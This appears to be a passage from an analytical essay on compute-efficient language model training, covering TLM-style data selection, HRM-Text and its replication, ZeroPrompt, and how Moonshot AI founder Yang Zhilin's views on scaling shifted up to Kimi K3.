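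Targeting a single benchmark made the models narrow. When the researchers chose text only for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 on it, compared with 40.4 when they targeted all ten benchmarks. But its average over the ten fell from 62.3 to 58.7, which was still the highest of any single-benchmark model. A model targeted at LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, scored 26.2 on the four-choice exam questions of MMLU, barely better than guessing. On 39 other benchmarks, even models trained on the text chosen for all ten scored about 2 points lower than those trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection.

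How selective to be depends on the compute available. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the best choice was the top 3% of the corpus. Around $10^{22}$ it was 10%, and at $10^{23}$ it was 30%. The researchers fitted the curve

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOPs and $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the best percentage to keep. A likely reason is that a bigger budget exhausts what the closest matches can teach, so variety becomes worth more than relevance.

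Large TLM's average budget of $7.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs is near the bottom of this range, where narrow selection works best, and TLM kept about 2% of its corpus. If the curve continued, filtering would stop helping at around $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, but that is far outside the tested range, and the researchers warn that another formula might fit better there. They also found that the best percentage to keep rises much more slowly when the model's size stays fixed and only training gets longer. Still, the trend suggests that TLM's success with a tiny part of a corpus is a poor guide to training much larger models.

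### A general model trained on tasks

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method close to the multi-task route. They trained a 1-billion-parameter text generator from random weights, entirely on instructions paired with responses rather than raw web text. The data came from large public collections of tasks, rewritten Wikipedia articles and mathematics problems. Training used 40 billion unique tokens, with some repeated for a total of 60 billion. The model scored 60.7 on MMLU and 84.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Both scores are competitive with those of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. By the paper's estimate, training took $10^{21}$ FLOPs, less than a quarter of what RoBERTa-Large used.

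The widely quoted price of about $1,500 is accurate for one run. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, which comes to $1,472 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The price doesn't cover the paper's dozen or so comparison runs, most of them about as large, or the language models that wrote some of the training answers. Leaving out those models is a bigger omission than any in TLM's compute figures, since Yao's team avoided neural retrievers so as not to depend on someone else's pretraining.

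HRM-Text's claim of 96 to 432 times less compute has the same weakness as TLM's comparison with RoBERTa. The 432 figure comes from a comparison with Qwen3.5 2B, a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers often train small models far past the compute-optimal point because this improves them without increasing the compute needed to run them. By contrast, HRM-Text needs more compute per answer than an ordinary network of its size because it passes each token through its layers repeatedly.

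The paper's comparisons at equal compute are more informative. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter Transformer, trained on the same kind of data to predict every token, scored 40.6 on MMLU. Training it to predict only the responses raised the score to 47.7, and letting it read each instruction in both directions raised the score to 53.2. The new architecture added the last 7.6 points. Wang and colleagues report no run of the same network on raw web text, so the effect of using task data instead is unmeasured. They also haven't shown similar savings above 1 billion parameters.

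In *Mimir*, a separate Danish team (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) checked the model and got 58.7 on MMLU and 84.8 on GSM8K, close to the original figures. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, they got 78.1, compared with the original 82.2. DROP is also the only benchmark where Wang's team had found signs that test questions in the training data raised the score, though only slightly.

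The Danish team also ran tests that the original paper had left out. HRM-Text scored 0.0 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and came last of 18 model configurations at summarising government reports. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues note that multiple-choice tasks dominate HRM-Text's training data. They then trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model with the same architecture on a broader mixture that included tool use and Danish. Its first version scored 56.7 on HumanEval but 45.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems on which HRM-Text scored 56.0. Training took about 8,000 hours on B200 GPUs, compared with 736 hours on the older H100 for HRM-Text.

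## Yang Zhilin's views on scaling before and after founding Moonshot AI

Among TLM's four authors, Yang has done the later work that is hardest to reconcile with the paper. He founded Moonshot AI in March 2023 to build general-purpose models, and pretraining one of them took roughly 39,000 times the compute of an average large TLM run. He has also said that scaling is the only thing in AI that really works. But he was already working on large general models before TLM and returned to general models right after it, so this may be less of a change of mind than it looks. The paper also had three other authors, so its claims were not his alone.

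### Large models before TLM

Yang earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and spent time at Google Brain and Meta AI, according to the short biography in ChinaTalk's translated interview, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He is first author of *Transformer-XL* and *XLNet*, two widely cited papers from 2019. Transformer-XL let Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, use more of the preceding text. XLNet was a general pretrained model that competed with BERT. ChinaTalk also lists him as a technical contributor to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models.

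In 2021 he, Yanan Zheng (TLM's joint first author) and others published *GPT Understands, Too*, a paper on adapting pretrained models with learned prompts. Around this time he was working at a company, Recurrent AI, and also publishing under a Tsinghua affiliation. Unlike TLM, most of his research assumed a large pretrained model.

### Adding tasks instead of parameters

Yang was last and corresponding author of *ZeroPrompt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Recurrent AI that appeared in January 2022, two months after TLM. The TLM paper had suggested multi-task training but had not tested it. *ZeroPrompt* tried it with about 1,000 tasks, while earlier multi-task projects had used a few dozen.

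The team collected 80 public Chinese-language datasets and more than 1,000 from the company's own products, and set aside about a quarter of the tasks for testing. For each classification task they kept only 128 labelled examples per category, because labels are expensive in practice. They wrote each task as a prompt with a description and the possible answers. After ordinary unsupervised pretraining, they trained the network on all the training tasks together, then tested it on the remaining tasks without giving it any labelled examples of them.

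| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples per category | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples | 800 tasks, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model beat the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 training tasks and by 2.1 points with 800. Having more examples explains only part of the narrower gap. The smallest model scored 4.8 points higher with 800 tasks than with 80, even though the total number of examples was the same.

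Xu and colleagues concluded that adding tasks can replace adding parameters and can improve training efficiency 30-fold in FLOPs. That figure is the ratio of the two model sizes, 12 billion to 0.4 billion parameters, so it doesn't account for the 2.1-point gap in their performance. The middle model is in some ways a better trade-off, since it came within 0.2 points of the largest with an eighth of the parameters.

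The 1.5-billion-parameter model also came within 4.7 points of RoBERTa-Large on the tasks where the team compared them, although RoBERTa-Large was fine-tuned separately for each task and ZeroPrompt had no labels for any of them. TLM lacks this zero-shot ability.

ZeroPrompt is less radical than TLM in that it keeps the unsupervised pretraining TLM was meant to replace. Its gains depend on the test tasks resembling the training tasks. When Xu and colleagues added more of the company's tasks, the average score on the public datasets didn't rise steadily, and they say their conclusion doesn't hold for arbitrary tasks.

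One of their measurements suggests why someone might still want the biggest model. Validation loss on the company's labelled tasks was about the same at all three sizes (0.19, 0.17 and 0.19), but larger models were better at predicting general text, with loss falling from 1.9 to 1.7 to 1.5.

### What he said in February 2024

A year after founding Moonshot, Yang gave two long interviews, to the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn and to Tencent News. He did not mention TLM in either, so any link between his views in 2024 and the 2021 paper is an inference.

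Yang told Overseas Unicorn that after 70 or 80 years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law", in ChinaTalk's translation. By this he meant increasing compute, data and the other inputs together. He was confident that Moonshot could reach a model of $10^{26}$ FLOPs within a year. That is about 1.3 million times the compute of an average large TLM run, or 23,000 times that of RoBERTa-Large. When Tencent News asked how likely the scaling law was to fail in the end, he put the probability at about zero.

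In the Tencent interview, Yang also said that researchers shouldn't use a new algorithm to solve a problem that scaling can solve, because the main value of a new algorithm is to make scaling work better. TLM fits the first part of this rule poorly, since it is a new procedure for reaching a score that RoBERTa had already reached through scale. Whether TLM makes scaling work better depends on how well it works with more compute. This is largely unknown, though the Apple-led study of matched pretraining data suggests that its saving would shrink.

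Yang also complained about what he called carving fine details, in which researchers invent odd architectures to gain a little on datasets of one or two million tokens. The complaint doesn't apply directly to the experiments that Yao and colleagues hoped to encourage, since they wanted results close to those of the best existing systems. But Yang clearly no longer trusted small gains on small datasets as a guide to what matters.

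Yang's comments on BERT are the most relevant to TLM. He thought an architecture worth scaling needed both scalability and generality, and that BERT was not general enough, because even a vastly larger version would be unable to write an article. The objection applies to every TLM model in the paper, since all of them were BERT-type networks. It applies less to the method, because retrieving relevant text doesn't require such a network, though a text generator trained for a single task would still lack the generality Yang wanted.

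Tencent News asked him to choose between one model for everything and many smaller specialised ones, and he chose one model. He also expected fine-tuning to disappear eventually. If a model can follow long instructions and keep a user's whole history in its context (the text it can take into account at once), a developer can adapt it by giving it more text, without changing its weights. TLM trains all the weights anew for every task, so his forecast conflicts with the paper on this point.

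### From more compute to more learning per token

By November 2024, Yang's emphasis had shifted. At the launch of a mathematical reasoning model, he said that the scaling law still held but that developers were now scaling different things, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. He thought pretraining had room for another half to one generation of models. After that, he expected good text to run short, because two decades of human writing on the internet set an upper limit, and extra compute might not directly help.

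His answer was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the successful ones. He said a hundred labelled examples could have a large effect because the model does the rest. This slightly resembles TLM's premise that models learn more efficiently from labels than from raw text, but Yang wanted a small amount of human input to improve reasoning in general rather than performance on one classification task.

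Moonshot addressed the same concern in pretraining with its next large release. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The network is divided into many parts, and only a few run on each token, so only 32 billion parameters are active at a time. The team defines token efficiency as the learning signal obtained from each token, and calls it a "critical scaling coefficient" because high-quality data is limited.

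To raise token efficiency, the team changed K2's optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, from the usual Adam to a version of the newer Muon. TLM's savings came from using fewer tokens, whereas the new optimizer was meant to extract more from each token. K2 trained on about 430 times as many tokens as an average large TLM run.

The TLM paper's compute formula, applied to active parameters only, gives an estimate for K2's pretraining:

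$$6 \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

This is about 3% of the $10^{26}$ that Yang had expected within a year, and K2 came out 17 months after the interview. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning, and Moonshot could have trained something larger without publishing it. Still, Yang seems to have greatly overestimated how fast the company would scale. K2 shows that Moonshot was scaling but also had strong reasons to care about efficiency.

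A few of the people who worked on the earlier papers may also have worked on K2. The K2 author list, as cited in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), includes Zhilin Yang, Xingcheng Yao and Yulun Du. TLM's first author is also named Xingcheng Yao, and one of ZeroPrompt's equal first authors is also named Yulun Du, although shared names don't prove that they are the same people.

In March 2026 Yang gave a talk called "How We Scaled Kimi K2.5" at Nvidia's GTC conference. He organised it around token efficiency, long context and groups of agents working together, and called the combination "Kimi's Scaling Strategy", according to a column by the Japanese firm Timewell. According to Li Wenyao (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, a Chinese news report of the talk, Yang said that scaling is no longer just a matter of piling up resources, and that gains in these three areas could multiply.

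A week later, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he described building large models as turning more energy into intelligence. He said scaling was the foundation of past progress, but described it as a contest in conversion efficiency, not a brute increase in power or computing, as Li (2026) reports in *2026中关村论坛*. He also argued that developers should challenge standards about ten years old, including Adam and the usual form of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate each token to the others.

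This sounds like the open experimentation that TLM was supposed to make affordable. But Moonshot's experience with the Muon optimizer suggests a limit to what small experiments can reveal. Muon had looked good in the company's tests. According to Li, some of the network's internal scores grew out of control and destabilised training only when the team extended Muon to K2's trillion parameters. The team had to add a correction before using it. A researcher trying Muon on TLM-sized networks could have discovered its benefit without encountering this problem.

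In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a larger model than K2. The company reported 2.8 trillion parameters and about 2.5 times K2's overall scaling efficiency, and described a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" (Kimi, 2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives K3 104 billion active parameters, so each training token takes over three times as much compute as one of K2's. Moonshot evidently did not use the efficiency gain to build a model like K2 with less compute.

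Pretraining had also remained important for longer than Yang's remarks in 2024 suggested. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report, describes the company's plan as increasing pretraining scale first. It contrasts this with the approach of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that had concentrated on making long contexts cheaper to run.

### Did he change his mind?

Yang's 2024 view of what kind of model to build is close to the opposite of the one in the TLM paper. The paper gives up generality, which Yang later made one of his two conditions for an architecture worth scaling. TLM was also meant for researchers with little compute, whereas Yang told Tencent News in 2024 that pure research would struggle to produce valuable breakthroughs and that industry would make more of them.

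The disagreement is smaller on efficiency. Even in February 2024, he said that developers following the scaling law compete by changing the relations within it. A mixture of experts, for example, allows more parameters for the same compute, and the extra efficiency becomes a company's advantage. ZeroPrompt had made a similar argument two years earlier for scaling the number of tasks. Both arguments are compatible with an interest in getting better results from a given amount of compute, which is also evident in TLM.

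The compute multiplier helps separate the two positions. A lab whose new method has a multiplier of $m$ can match the old result with $1/m$ of the compute, or use the same compute to get a result that would have needed $m$ times as much with the old method. TLM is an example of the first option, with an $m$ of about 57 against RoBERTa-Large. Moonshot takes the second, with a reported gain of about 2.5 between K2 and K3 across general use. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because TLM's applies to one task at a time.

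"Less compute" and "more compute" need not contradict each other, because they can be two uses of the same kind of improvement. The continuity reading is weaker when it treats TLM as an early version of Moonshot's approach to token efficiency. TLM saves compute by discarding text that one task doesn't need, but a general model needs much of that text, whereas Muon can help with any text. Neither Yang in his interviews nor Moonshot in its account of K2 traces the company's methods back to TLM.

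The dates also make it less likely that Yang simply converted to scaling after TLM. He told Tencent News that he learned to put scale before clever algorithms at Google, where he began working on Transformer language models at the end of 2018. If so, he already held that view when he co-wrote the TLM paper three years later, and perhaps saw its method as useful for people without Google's resources. But he said this in 2024, while Moonshot was raising more than $1 billion, and a founder who needs money for computing has a reason to present himself as a long-standing believer in scale.

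Efficiency was a technical goal for Moonshot, but the company's circumstances could also explain some of the later talk about it, because Moonshot had its best chance of winning when companies competed on efficiency. According to KrASIA, Yang told reporters in November 2024 that pretraining budgets rising from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion might be unsustainable, and that a period when new ideas mattered more than compute would favour his company.

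Yang did change his position on sharing models. In February 2024 he thought it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to release it openly, and Moonshot has since published the weights of both K2 and K3. Outsiders can therefore download and adapt a strong general model, which TLM did not offer. But Kimi recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators, far more than the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey typically had. Most of the researchers TLM was written for could not run K3 on their own machines or train a comparable model.
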